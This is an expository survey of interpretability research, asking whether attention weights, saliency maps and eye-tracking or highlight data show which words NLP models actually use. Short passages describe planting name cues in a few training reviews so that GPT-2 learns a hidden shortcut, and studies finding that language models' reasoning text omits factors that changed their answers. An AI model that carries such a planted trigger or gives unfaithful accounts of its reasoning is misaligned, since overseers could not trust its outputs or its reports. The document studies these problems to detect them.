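In question answering, it is clearer which words people should look for. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) asked whether cheap eye tracking could replace highlights as the standard for judging a model's importance maps. The participants (126 for English, 51 for Spanish and 19 for German) saw a question and then looked for the answer in a short text while an ordinary webcam tracked their eyes. Other people had already marked the answer in each text, so the marked words are the answer itself rather than someone's reasons for choosing a label.

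The average reading times predicted the marked words with a mean AUC of about 0.60 in English and Spanish and about 0.70 in German, not far above the chance level of 0.50. The English texts average 97 tokens and the marked answers fewer than three. At an AUC of 0.60, people looked longer at about 38 other words in the text than at a typical answer word.

Even this modest match may have little to do with the question. Suppose half the words in a text are function words, the answer consists of content words, and readers look longer at every content word than at any function word. The AUC would be about 0.75 even if readers paid no special attention to the answer. A baseline that ignores the question, such as word length, would show how much of the observed AUC could arise regardless of the question.

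Some of the mismatch is due to the webcam. When Brandl and colleagues recorded ten people with the same laptop and lighting, the tracking software's average accuracy was 54 percent for people without glasses and 20 percent for people with them. For some of the English texts, they also recruited 19 unpaid volunteers, whose recordings were more accurate than the paid workers'. The volunteers' gaze predicted the answers with a median AUC of 0.77 to 0.81. Across the main dataset, removing wrong answers and recordings below 20 percent accuracy barely raised the AUC, but that cut-off is lenient, so recording quality could still have a large effect.

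In English, gaze also predicted the answer less well the later it appeared in the text. Brandl and colleagues suspect that people stop reading once they find the answer. An early answer would then stand out because most of the text gets little attention, but by the time people reach a late one, they have already spent time on everything before it. If so, reading time partly reflects the search for the answer, which highlights don't show.

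Despite the weak match, gaze and marked answers often produced similar rankings of the methods for computing a model's importance maps. Brandl and colleagues fine-tuned four multilingual transformers in each language and ranked five such methods, once by how well their maps agreed with gaze and once by how well they agreed with the marked answers. The two rankings correlated significantly in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and language, with coefficients between 0.52 and 0.97. A correlation of 0.52 can't be significant with only five data points, so the test must have used more observations, perhaps from separate training runs. If those weren't independent, the significance is overstated.

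Average attention in the first layer tended to rank higher when methods were compared with gaze than when they were compared with the marked answers. This fits the earlier finding that early layers match reading times well. Layer-wise relevance propagation picked out the marked answers with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.96, generally better than the gaze of the people who were looking for them. Someone choosing the method that best agrees with people could therefore choose differently depending on whether they compare it with gaze or marked answers.

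### What highlights leave out

The words people highlight depend on the instructions. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked people labelling sentiment to mark all the words that showed evidence for their label. For commonsense questions, they asked people to mark each word whose removal would lower their confidence in their answer. In the phrase "a wonderful, delicious meal", the first instruction covers both adjectives. The second, taken literally, may cover neither, because removing one adjective still leaves enough evidence to call the phrase positive. Someone who only wants to justify the label may mark just one.

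Many datasets give annotators the correct label and ask which words support it, so the highlights explain a label the annotators didn't choose. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues let people choose their own labels instead, partly because people are bad at explaining other people's choices.

Even people who choose the same label can mark different words. For the commonsense question "Where would you find people standing in a line outside?", people who answer "bus depot" may have chosen it because of "people standing", "a line outside", or the whole phrase. A model that matches one of these highlights will partly miss the others, though it may have used good evidence.

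Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues looked for such differences between groups. Their 744 annotators belonged to six groups, defined by whether they were Black, Latino or White and whether they were under 36 or over 37 years old. For each of 1,243 texts, one person from each group chose a label and highlighted the text. The study compared highlights only for the 522 texts that all six people labelled the same way. White annotators' highlights were on average more similar to those of other groups, while young Black annotators' highlights were less similar, especially on the sentiment texts.

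Each text had only one annotator from each group, which makes it hard to separate group differences from individual ones. There is no way to check, for example, whether two young Black annotators would have agreed with each other more than with anyone else. The differences may partly reflect individual highlighting habits, such as whether someone marks single words or whole phrases.

The same caution applies to Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues' conclusion that models align best with older annotators, White annotators or both. They compared the highlights with maps from 16 transformers. In the sentiment datasets, relevance scores matched the older annotators better in every ethnic group, except for White annotators on film reviews. But with relevance propagation, the models' average match was close to chance. The average token F1 was 0.29, and people had marked between 30 and 33 percent of the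 words. If a person and a random map each mark 30 percent of a text, their expected token F1 is about 0.30.

The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. This could come from differences in the share of words each group marked, because the researchers had each model map mark the same share as the group it was compared with. If one group marked 28 percent of words and another 33 percent, random maps would already produce a gap of about 0.05. This would affect all 16 models in the same direction, so their consistency is little evidence that the groups differ in how well they match the models. Comparing each group with random maps would show whether any of the gap remains. Agreement also fell as models got larger in most of the tests, the opposite of what Kalyvas and colleagues found for edits, but the scores were so close to chance that this trend is weak evidence.

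Combining annotators can hide their differences. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied two hate speech datasets and used Krippendorff's alpha for agreement,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. For English posts, alpha was 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights, so the annotators disagreed about words roughly half as much as chance would predict. For Brazilian Instagram comments, which two experts annotated, it was 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights.

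Muscato and colleagues object to the common practice of keeping only the words that a majority marked. If three people each mark a different word, no word is kept, although all three gave a reason. Recording the share of people who marked each word preserves the disagreement, so a model can get some credit for a word that one person in three found decisive.

### What eye movements leave out

De Langis and Kang point out that a single fixation can take in about 21 characters, so people can read a short word without looking directly at it. A word with a reading time of zero may therefore still have played a part in how they understood the text. For example, the word "not" can reverse a review's meaning, and a reader may take it in while looking at the word beside it.

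Eye movements also don't reflect when readers retrieve memories. If a review calls a film "as good as his last one", whether that is praise depends on what the reader remembers about the last film, and the reader can remember it without looking longer at any word. A highlight wouldn't show this either, because the decisive information isn't in the text.

Long looks can also be a sign of difficulty. In the webcam data, longer total reading times for a text went with lower accuracy, with correlations ranging from −0.23 in English to −0.54 in German. More reading time therefore doesn't necessarily mean better use of the evidence, though these whole-text figures don't show why people looked longer at particular words.

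Gaze still carries some information about judgement. Alacam, Hoeken and Zarrieß (2024), in *Eyes Don't Lie*, found that total looking time and the number of fixations correlate with how hateful annotators find a text. Alacam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025) report that gaze patterns are also useful indicators of uncertainty. A long look at an insult therefore doesn't, by itself, show whether the reader finds it hateful or can't decide whether it is.

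### Choosing a human record

Highlights are better for testing whether a model's map will look reasonable to people, because they show which words people offer as reasons. Researchers should collect them from several people who resemble the map's intended users and keep their disagreements in the data. Eye movements are better for testing whether a model processes text as readers do, if the comparison controls for word length and frequency. For a particular task, rereading time is probably more useful than total reading time because it depends more on the reader's goal.

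A direct comparison would need highlights and good eye tracking for the same texts and the same classification task. Much of this data already exists, because the 263 film-review sentences that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues had people highlight come from ZuCo, which includes laboratory eye tracking for them. The annotators and readers are different people, and ZuCo's readers didn't have to rate most of the sentences they read, but the recordings are far more precise than a webcam's.

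To find out which words a person's label depended on, researchers would have to change the text and see whether the label changes, as they do with models. Someone who has read the full sentence can't judge an altered version as if they hadn't, so each version would need different readers. Zou and colleagues did something similar when they kept a set of marked words only if another person could answer the question from those words alone. This shows that the marked words were sufficient, but the person who marked them may have relied on other words.

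## Does an importance map show which words the model used?

Researchers can test directly whether a network's output depends on the words that an importance map scores highest. If it doesn't, a mismatch between the map and human highlights or reading times may come from the map's scores rather than from the words the model used.

### The dispute over attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly tested bidirectional recurrent networks with one layer of attention, much like the network whose weights came closest to people's highlights on Yelp. They argued that if highly weighted words are responsible for the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and moving the weight to other words should change the output.

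Kendall's tau measures agreement between two importance maps as the share of word pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On long IMDB film reviews, attention and gradients had a tau of 0.37, which means they ordered about 69 percent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 percent by chance. Attention and deletion scores had a tau of about 0.30. For posts about hockey or baseball, both values were below 0.15.

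Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the output, even when one word had received most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the label probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the alternative weights were highest on "was", yet the probability of "positive" stayed at 0.01.

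The arithmetic of the final layer shows why such alternatives are easy to find. With two labels, the network computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i s_i\Big), \qquad s_i = \theta^\top h_i ,$$

where $\theta$ holds the final layer's learned numbers and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose three hidden states have values $s_i$ of 4, 0 and 2. Putting half the weight on each of the first two gives an average of 2, and so does putting all of it on the third. The probability is 0.88 either way, although the two maps have no word in common. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so there are far more ways to reach the same average. The limit of 0.01 is also lenient for confident predictions. If the probability is already 0.01, any weights that make the review look even more negative will pass.

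Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace chose those weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that normally computes them, so they didn't show that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

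Their own experiments began by forcing the network to weight all positions equally. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets, because attention that a network doesn't need can't explain much. For the others, they also trained a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and gave it different sets of attention weights:

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | IMDB |
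|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network: | | | | |
| Learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word network: | | | | |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

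The word-by-word network did better with the recurrent network's weights than with its own, so the recurrent network's weights contain information about which words are useful, and a different network can use it.

The adversary in the last row is a complete recurrent network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to imitate the original's outputs with different attention. Its training minimised

$$|\hat{y}_a - \hat{y}_b| - \lambda\, D(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

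where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ the original, $D$ the KL divergence and $\lambda$ the reward for differing. Such networks exist. On all four datasets, some adversary came within 0.01 of the original's F1 score with clearly different attention. But as the table shows, an adversary's weights were worse than equal weights for the word-by-word network on both film datasets. On anemia they were as good as the originals. The diabetes figure is harder to interpret, because the adversary in this test was an extreme one that had itself become less accurate.

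In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith tested networks that sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible labels. They removed some attention weights by setting them to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the label changed. In networks with attention over sentences, removing the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but for 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the label.

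Removing position $i$ changes the weighted sum $c$ by

$$c' - c = \frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(c - h_i).$$

The effect of removing a weight depends on its size and on how much the hidden state differs from the average $c$. Removing a weight of 0.5 on a state close to $c$ can have almost no effect. An attention map shows only the weights.

Serrano and Smith also removed positions one after another until the label changed. They compared removing them in order of attention with removing them in an order based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output responds to each attention weight. In all 16 networks whose hidden states mix information from several words or sentences, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

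In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree with Jain and Wallace's central warning that researchers can't treat attention as the one true account of how a network reached its output. Their evidence that trained weights tend to favour useful words is still valid, and it fits Serrano and Smith's conclusion that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. An attention map can therefore match human highlights because both favour useful words, even if the network's label would have stayed the same without them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still defends attention as a partial explanation, but tests it by removing the most-attended sentences and observing the prediction.

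### A weight on a hidden state is not a weight on a word

The adversary for IMDB has an F1 score of 0.905, but the word-by-word network scores only 0.700 when it uses the adversary's weights. The most likely reason is that the hidden states the adversary gives the most weight contain information from other words. The word-by-word network can't use that information because it receives only the word at each position.

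A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each hidden state is a mixture of word vectors, and $m_{ti}$ is the share of word $i$ in the state at position $t$. The word's share in the weighted sum is then

$$w_i = \sum_t \alpha_t\, m_{ti}.$$

When a left-to-right network reads "wonderful food tonight", its second state might be 80 percent "wonderful" and 20 percent "food". Its third might be 70 percent "wonderful", 20 percent "food" and 10 percent "tonight".

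| | wonderful | food | tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Word's share in the sum | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

If a person highlights "wonderful", the attention map has an AUC of 0, the worst possible, while the words' actual shares have an AUC of 1. Real recurrent networks combine words in more complicated ways, but their states can similarly carry an early word forward.

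This could explain why the left-to-right network matched people's highlights so poorly on Yelp. Only its late states summarise most of the review, so its attention may concentrate there whichever words it relies on. If this hypothesis is right, the network's attention weights should shift towards the end of a review, and deletion scores from the same network should match the highlights better than its attention does. If the deletion scores match just as poorly, the network probably does rely on different words from the ones people highlight.

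Jain and Wallace's test of a network without mixing, which processes each word separately before applying attention, supports the general point. Its attention had a tau of about 0.65 with gradients on IMDB, compared with 0.37 for the recurrent network. Part of this increase arises because they held the attention weights fixed while computing the gradients, so in the simpler network each word's gradient is directly scaled by its weight. Deletion scores don't have this problem, and their agreement with attention was also higher in the simpler network, by about 0.375 on average.

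Serrano and Smith found the same pattern. In networks without mixing, labels changed after far fewer removals, and attention identified important positions about as well as gradients did. But these networks were less accurate. On Yelp, removing the recurrent layer from a network with attention over words lowered accuracy from 62.3 to 58.2 percent.

### Testing a map by changing the text

*Order in the Court* (2021) describes several attempts to improve attention maps, such as accounting for the size of each weighted vector. It also cites the objection that researchers could simply use saliency scores instead. Those scores were designed to measure importance, but they need testing too.

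Two common tests measure what happens when one keeps or removes the words with the highest scores. If $f(x)$ is the probability of the label the model chose, and $E$ is the set of top words, then

$$\mathrm{Suff} = f(x) - f(\text{only } E), \qquad \mathrm{Comp} = f(x) - f(\text{all but } E).$$

A low sufficiency score means that the top words are enough to support the label, and a high comprehensiveness score means that the prediction depended on them. In the sentence about the slow waiter, the probability of "positive" is 0.70 and deleting "wonderful" lowers it to 0.22, so the comprehensiveness of that word is 0.48. If "wonderful" alone gave a probability of 0.68, its sufficiency would be 0.02.

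These tests work less well when words modify or duplicate one another, as in "a wonderful, delicious meal". Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests rely on the assumption that each part of a text contributes independently, which the two researchers don't necessarily endorse.

The altered texts also differ from the texts the model learned from. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask token. Every score depends on BERT's output for the mask alone. The mask never appeared during this training, so that output may reflect random starting values and other settings rather than anything BERT learned about sentiment.

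For a particular trained model, the replacement certainly caused the change in output. But the change is hard to interpret, because the importance score partly reflects how the model reacts to a strange input, whereas people expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

Hase and colleagues propose including such inputs in training. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. The method doesn't help with testing an existing model, because retraining produces a different one.

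Hase and colleagues also compared saliency methods with random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best test score. With equal computing time, only their own search method consistently beat random search; LIME and integrated gradients did not. Search has an advantage here because it optimises the test score directly, and it might find sets of words that score well just because the altered text is odd.

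### Planted cues

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoid the problem by putting the altered texts into the training data. They copy some real texts, insert invented tokens and set the label according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token always means "positive" and another always means "negative". In harder versions, a token affects the label only if a second one is present, or the order of two tokens determines the label.

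Bastings and colleagues confirm that a network relies on the planted tokens by testing it on texts in which only those tokens predict the label. Their BERT and recurrent networks labelled at least 99.7 percent of these texts correctly, while networks trained on the original data got 50 percent, which is chance. The researchers therefore know which tokens should come first in a faithful map. They score each map by the share of planted tokens among its top $k$, where $k$ is the number planted, and by how far down the ranking one must go to find them all.

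Some of the most popular versions of saliency methods did poorly even with simple cues, while a method that others had considered too simple worked very well for BERT. Results depended on small choices, such as how to combine the gradients for one word or which baseline to use with integrated gradients. A method that finds an invented token, which has no other meaning, may still miss a word like "but", whose effect depends on the clauses around it.

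Bastings and colleagues also show that methods can disagree widely about a single prediction. In a film-review sentence that BERT classified, the name "eastwood" scored highest of all the words under the L2 norm of the gradient, lowest under gradient times input and LIME, and in the middle under integrated gradients. Some of this disagreement may come from how the methods define importance, since only the L2 norm leaves out whether a word counts for or against the label. But a developer could not clearly tell from these maps whether the model associates names with a label.

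Agreement is higher on average than in this example. In Jain and Wallace's recurrent networks, gradients and deletion scores generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by a tau of 0.2 or more. Attention and deletion had an average tau of about 0.3, so gradients and deletion probably had a tau of around 0.5, which would mean they ordered about three in four word pairs the same way. When two saliency maps from one model differ this much, they can't both match a person's highlights equally well throughout, so a low match with one of them is weak evidence about the model.

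### Can agreement with people show that a map is faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't tell by looking at an importance map whether it is faithful, meaning whether it shows the words the model used, because anyone who understood the model's reasoning wouldn't need a map. When people approve of a map, they are judging whether the words it marks look like sensible reasons. Comparing the map with words that annotators highlighted in advance doesn't help, since the annotators know no more about the model's reasoning than people who see the map later.

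They add that a faithful map must explain wrong labels as well as right ones. If a model calls the waiter sentence negative because of "slow", the map should highlight "slow". Comparing the map with highlights for the correct label would penalise it for the model's mistake. Testing whether people make better decisions with the maps doesn't help either, since people would also do better with the fictional punctuation system's false maps.

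People can sometimes know what a model used. Bastings and colleagues know that their networks use the planted tokens, even though they don't understand everything else the networks do. They know this because they controlled the training data and checked the results, not because the tokens look like good reasons, so Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusion still holds for ordinary highlights. If other evidence shows that a model must be using the same words as people, a faithful map should agree with the highlights, but we know what the model used from that evidence and not from the agreement.

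*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a related argument about language models that explain human decisions. It describes a system in which one part predicts a choice and another writes reasons for it afterwards. Such a system could be accurate and convincing without identifying what caused the choice. Similarly, a classifier with a separate program that highlights sensible words would pass a comparison with human highlights even if the classifier didn't use those words.

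### Plausible maps and their users

A map's agreement with people can still matter to its users. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible account of a decision, even if it isn't faithful. Under that definition, human judgement is the right test. A reader who wants to check a label may also find the relevant passage faster if the map highlights what people would highlight, and it makes little difference for that purpose whether the model used the passage.

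A map's faithfulness matters a great deal if the user wants to know whether to trust the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a map of the reasons for it. A plausible but unfaithful map may be the worst case, because the judge will believe that the model used acceptable evidence. They also cite findings that even experts trust explanations too much.

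One practical test of an explanation is whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applied this test to three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and had to guess that model's answer to another question about the same passage, first without an explanation and then with one. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of exactly correct guesses.

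| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most important word or token, named in a sentence | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The same kind of evidence, rewritten more fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Model's reasons, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Hong and Roth found the important words and sentences by changing the passage and observing the answer. Single words didn't help the predictor, and adding the second and third most important words helped only slightly. A map over the full text might help more, since it shows every word's score in context. The fluent rewriting helped much less than the plain sentence, so an explanation that reads well isn't necessarily more informative.

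The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Reasoning from one Llama model raised correct guesses about that model by 24.0 points and correct guesses about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage and the question rather than about how that model works. In both of Hong and Roth's printed examples, the reasoning also directly addresses the second question, although it was supposed to explain the answer to the first. If this was common, the reasoning sometimes contained the answer that the predictor was supposed to guess.

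Hong and Roth leave open how closely the results would match those for human predictors. One reason to doubt a close match is an experiment, cited in *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), in which people reading a model's reasoning failed to identify which steps had influenced later ones.

### Large language models

Levy and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning text can help it find the answer without faithfully explaining how it did so. A model produces one token at a time, and the tokens so far are all it carries over from one step to the next. They compare the model to a person who loses their memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person only has to write what they will need next, and may use abbreviations that mean something else to an outsider.

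In the studies they review, models sometimes leave out factors that changed their answer, ignore details of their own reasoning text, or answer correctly after being trained to produce irrelevant reasoning. These findings don't show that every stated reason is false, but they mean that when a language model lists the words behind its label, the list needs the same tests as any other map, even if it closely matches people's highlights.

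It is also hard to tell from attention which words a large model used. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines a model that was told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. At the point where the model used or avoided the word, its average attention to the word's mention in the instruction was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages don't explain why the outputs differed, though individual attention heads could have behaved differently. The paper describes attention as showing where information is routed, not whether the model uses it.

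Outsiders can't run even this test on many commercial models, because the companies don't release the weights or gradients. Researchers can still delete words and compare the answers, or ask the model which words mattered. If the model returns only a label, they have to repeat each request and count the answers to estimate the probability. With a true probability of 0.7, an estimate from 20 independent runs has a standard error of about 0.10. That is precise enough to detect the effect of deleting "wonderful" from the waiter sentence, which lowers the probability by 0.48, but not the effect of deleting "food", which lowers it by 0.03.

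## Does a mismatch mean that the model relies on the wrong evidence?

If deleting a word changes a classifier's output, but people didn't rely on that word when they chose their label, the difference between their importance maps is real. The model may be using a shortcut or valid evidence that people didn't need. Accuracy on ordinary test data can't separate these explanations, because a shortcut usually fails only when the data change. Researchers therefore change the suspected cue, keep the correct label the same, and check whether the model still predicts that label.

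### Names, filler words and writing style

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) cut film reviews down to two sentences and trained GPT-2 to label them as positive or negative. In 72 of about 25,000 training reviews, they replaced the actor's name with one name if the review was positive and another if it was negative. They then tested the model on new reviews with different names inserted.

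| Share labelled correctly | Original name | Name agrees with the review | Name contradicts the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative reviews | 70% | 87% | 33% |

On average, a name that agreed with the review raised accuracy from 77 to 92 percent, and a name that contradicted it lowered accuracy to 44 percent, which is worse than guessing. When 1 percent of the training reviews contained a planted name, GPT-2 mislabelled every test review that contained a contradicting name. Even when each name appeared in only about 25 training reviews, a fifth of which had the opposite label, a contradicting name still lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

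Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in GPT-2's late layers, which attended strongly to the names and pushed the output towards a label. Switching these heads off reduced the average loss from 30 points to 6 and hardly affected accuracy on reviews with their original names. Few people would highlight an actor's name as the reason they called a review negative, so a mismatch with human highlights would point to a real fault in this case.

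Some shortcuts, such as a formal style, run through a whole text instead of belonging to any one word. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite Yelp reviews so that formal language went with high ratings and casual language with low ones. BERT, trained on these reviews, predicted the star rating with 61 percent accuracy, which fell to 42 percent when they reversed the pattern. The effect was larger for a word that a reader could highlight, "honestly", which they inserted more often the higher the rating. In that case, accuracy fell from 63 to 36 percent.

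Zhou and colleagues also tested three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The Llama scores mostly fell less than BERT's, with some exceptions. For example, when formal and casual language were swapped, Llama 3's F1 score fell from 0.65 to 0.40, a slightly larger drop than BERT's. All these drops overstate the harm somewhat, because they compare texts where the cue misleads the model with texts where it helps. The unchanged names in the actor experiment are a fairer baseline.

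### A suspicious cue may have no effect

Experiments with planted cues show that classifiers can rely on the wrong evidence, but not how often they do so in real data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead searches existing datasets for cues. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes a small program to detect each one. The researchers keep the patterns that occur with a particular label more often than chance would predict. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops, the classifier depended on the pattern.

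They tested ten patterns on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model depended on the combination of "always" or "every" in one sentence with "never" or "no" in the other, although this combination raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether a model uses a cue, but it doesn't show that the model does.

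BERT's dependence on such patterns made it less accurate on some kinds of examples. It labeled roughly 84 percent of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly, but only about 52 percent in HANS, a test set in which words shared by the two sentences are often misleading. In another dataset, where the task was to detect toxic comments, six of the ten patterns involved words for groups of people, such as religious or ethnic groups. BERT classified about 93 percent of all comments correctly. When the comments were divided by the identity they mentioned and by whether they were toxic, it classified only 59 percent correctly in the worst subset.

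For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava found no dependence on the 13 patterns they tested in two film-review datasets. Removing the patterns lowered the probability by less than 0.01 on average. They consider this the right result because the task is about sentiment words. But the edited reviews had to keep their sentiment, so other words must still have expressed it. The result shows that BERT didn't need one particular word, but it is little evidence of whether BERT uses sentiment words in general. It also comes from a single training run, and the actor experiment shows that a sentiment classifier can learn a shortcut if the training data contain one.

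### Confident answers to meaningless fragments

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) produced strange mismatches between people and models by repeatedly removing the word with the lowest gradient-based score for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. In one example, a model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When they shortened the question to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

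Feng and colleagues shortened questions about paragraphs, questions about images, and one sentence in each sentence pair to between 1.5 and 2.3 words on average. People could no longer do the tasks well. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32, and the share of sentence pairs for which they correctly recognised that one sentence followed from the other fell from 76 to 28 percent. When people chose between these fragments and random words from the same text, they showed little preference on most tasks. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment classification but give no figures.

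The model's answer to the one-word question "did" does not prove that it relied on that word in the full question. The model still had the full paragraph and may have picked the phrase that looked most like an answer. A one-word question also differs greatly from anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles a normal question. Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, because ordinary training never teaches a model to lower its confidence when its input makes no sense.

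They then trained the models to be less certain about such fragments. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, but the shortest versions of questions about a paragraph that kept the same answer grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average. The Tesla question could now be shortened only to "spend Astor money on ?", which a person can at least interpret. This fits the overconfidence explanation, since the models stayed about as accurate without relying on the meaningless fragments.

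Shortcuts probably contributed too. When Feng and colleagues gave the shortened sentence pairs to a network with a different design, it chose the same one of three labels as the original network 81 percent of the time. The shortened pairs must often contain something that both networks had learned to associate with the label, because two networks behaving erratically would be unlikely to agree so often.

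### Many sets of words can support the same label

A model can also rely on different words from a reader and still use good evidence. Imagine a favourable review with six phrases, any two of which are enough to show that the writer liked the restaurant. There are 15 possible pairs. If a person and a model each rely on a pair chosen at random, they will have no phrase in common 40 percent of the time, even though both pairs support the right answer.

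Evidence can also consist of many weak cues. If the words of a text are independent of one another once the label is fixed, the odds that the text is positive are

$$\frac{P(\text{pos} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{neg} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{pos})}{P(\text{neg})} \prod_i r_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{P(w_i \mid \text{pos})}{P(w_i \mid \text{neg})}.$$

Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and a review has 100 words. Sixty of them are 1.1 times as common in positive reviews, and the other forty are 1.1 times as common in negative ones. The odds that the review is positive are then $1.1^{60-40} \approx 6.7$, a probability of 0.87. Deleting any one word changes this by only about 0.01, so every saliency score would be tiny, and no reader would highlight these words. Real words aren't independent, so the combined evidence is usually weaker than this formula suggests, but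 many weak cues together can still predict the label well.

This is one way a model could be accurate without resembling readers, as XLNet was on the film plots. But the weak cues may not be valid. The formal style in the rewritten Yelp reviews also consisted of many small cues, and it failed when Zhou and colleagues reversed it.

### Are the highlighted words enough for a model?

If people's highlights contained all the evidence a model needs, the model should reach the same label from those words alone. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested this with six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but when only the highlighted words were kept, its confidence in its original label fell more than the simpler models' did in five of the six datasets. A strong model may rely more on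 the context that highlights leave out, or it may be more sensitive to broken sentences.

A small loss of confidence doesn't prove that the highlights were enough, because some models favour one label even when they receive an empty text. Carton and colleagues correct for this. In the notation used earlier for deletion tests, their corrected score is

$$1 - \frac{f(x) - f(\text{only } E)}{f(x) - f(\text{empty text})},$$

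where $E$ is now the set of highlighted words. Suppose a model gives "no personal attack" a probability of 0.95 for a full comment, 0.91 for the highlighted words and 0.90 for no words at all. The loss of 0.04 seems small, but the loss for an empty text is only 0.05, so the corrected score is just 0.2 out of 1.

They also measured RoBERTa's accuracy when it received only the highlighted words. The highlights worked well for full film reviews, claim checking and reading comprehension, gave mixed results for sentence pairs, and worked poorly for short film-review excerpts and personal attacks. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with the highlights than with the full text in at least one version of the test. Human highlights can evidently help a model by removing distractions, even if the model wouldn't have selected those words.

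The results depend on the model's training data. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) warns that training a model on full texts makes highlights seem less useful than they are, while training it on highlights alone makes them seem more useful. The highlights themselves may give away the label. In the sentence pairs, people marked nearly 40 percent of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but only 16 percent when the two were neutral. A model trained on the highlights could partly learn to predict the label from the amount of text left.

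A model can fail the test because of a flaw in the human highlights or in the model itself. Carton and colleagues give an example of each, and in both, RoBERTa lost almost all its confidence when it received only the highlighted words. In the first, a person supported the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997 by highlighting the release date but not the album's title, so the highlights didn't identify what had come out on that date. In the second, one sentence says that a man sits on a couch and the other that he is laying down. The person highlighted "sits" and "laying", which is enough to show the contradiction. Carton and colleagues attribute this failure to the model, which hadn't learned that the two words conflict.

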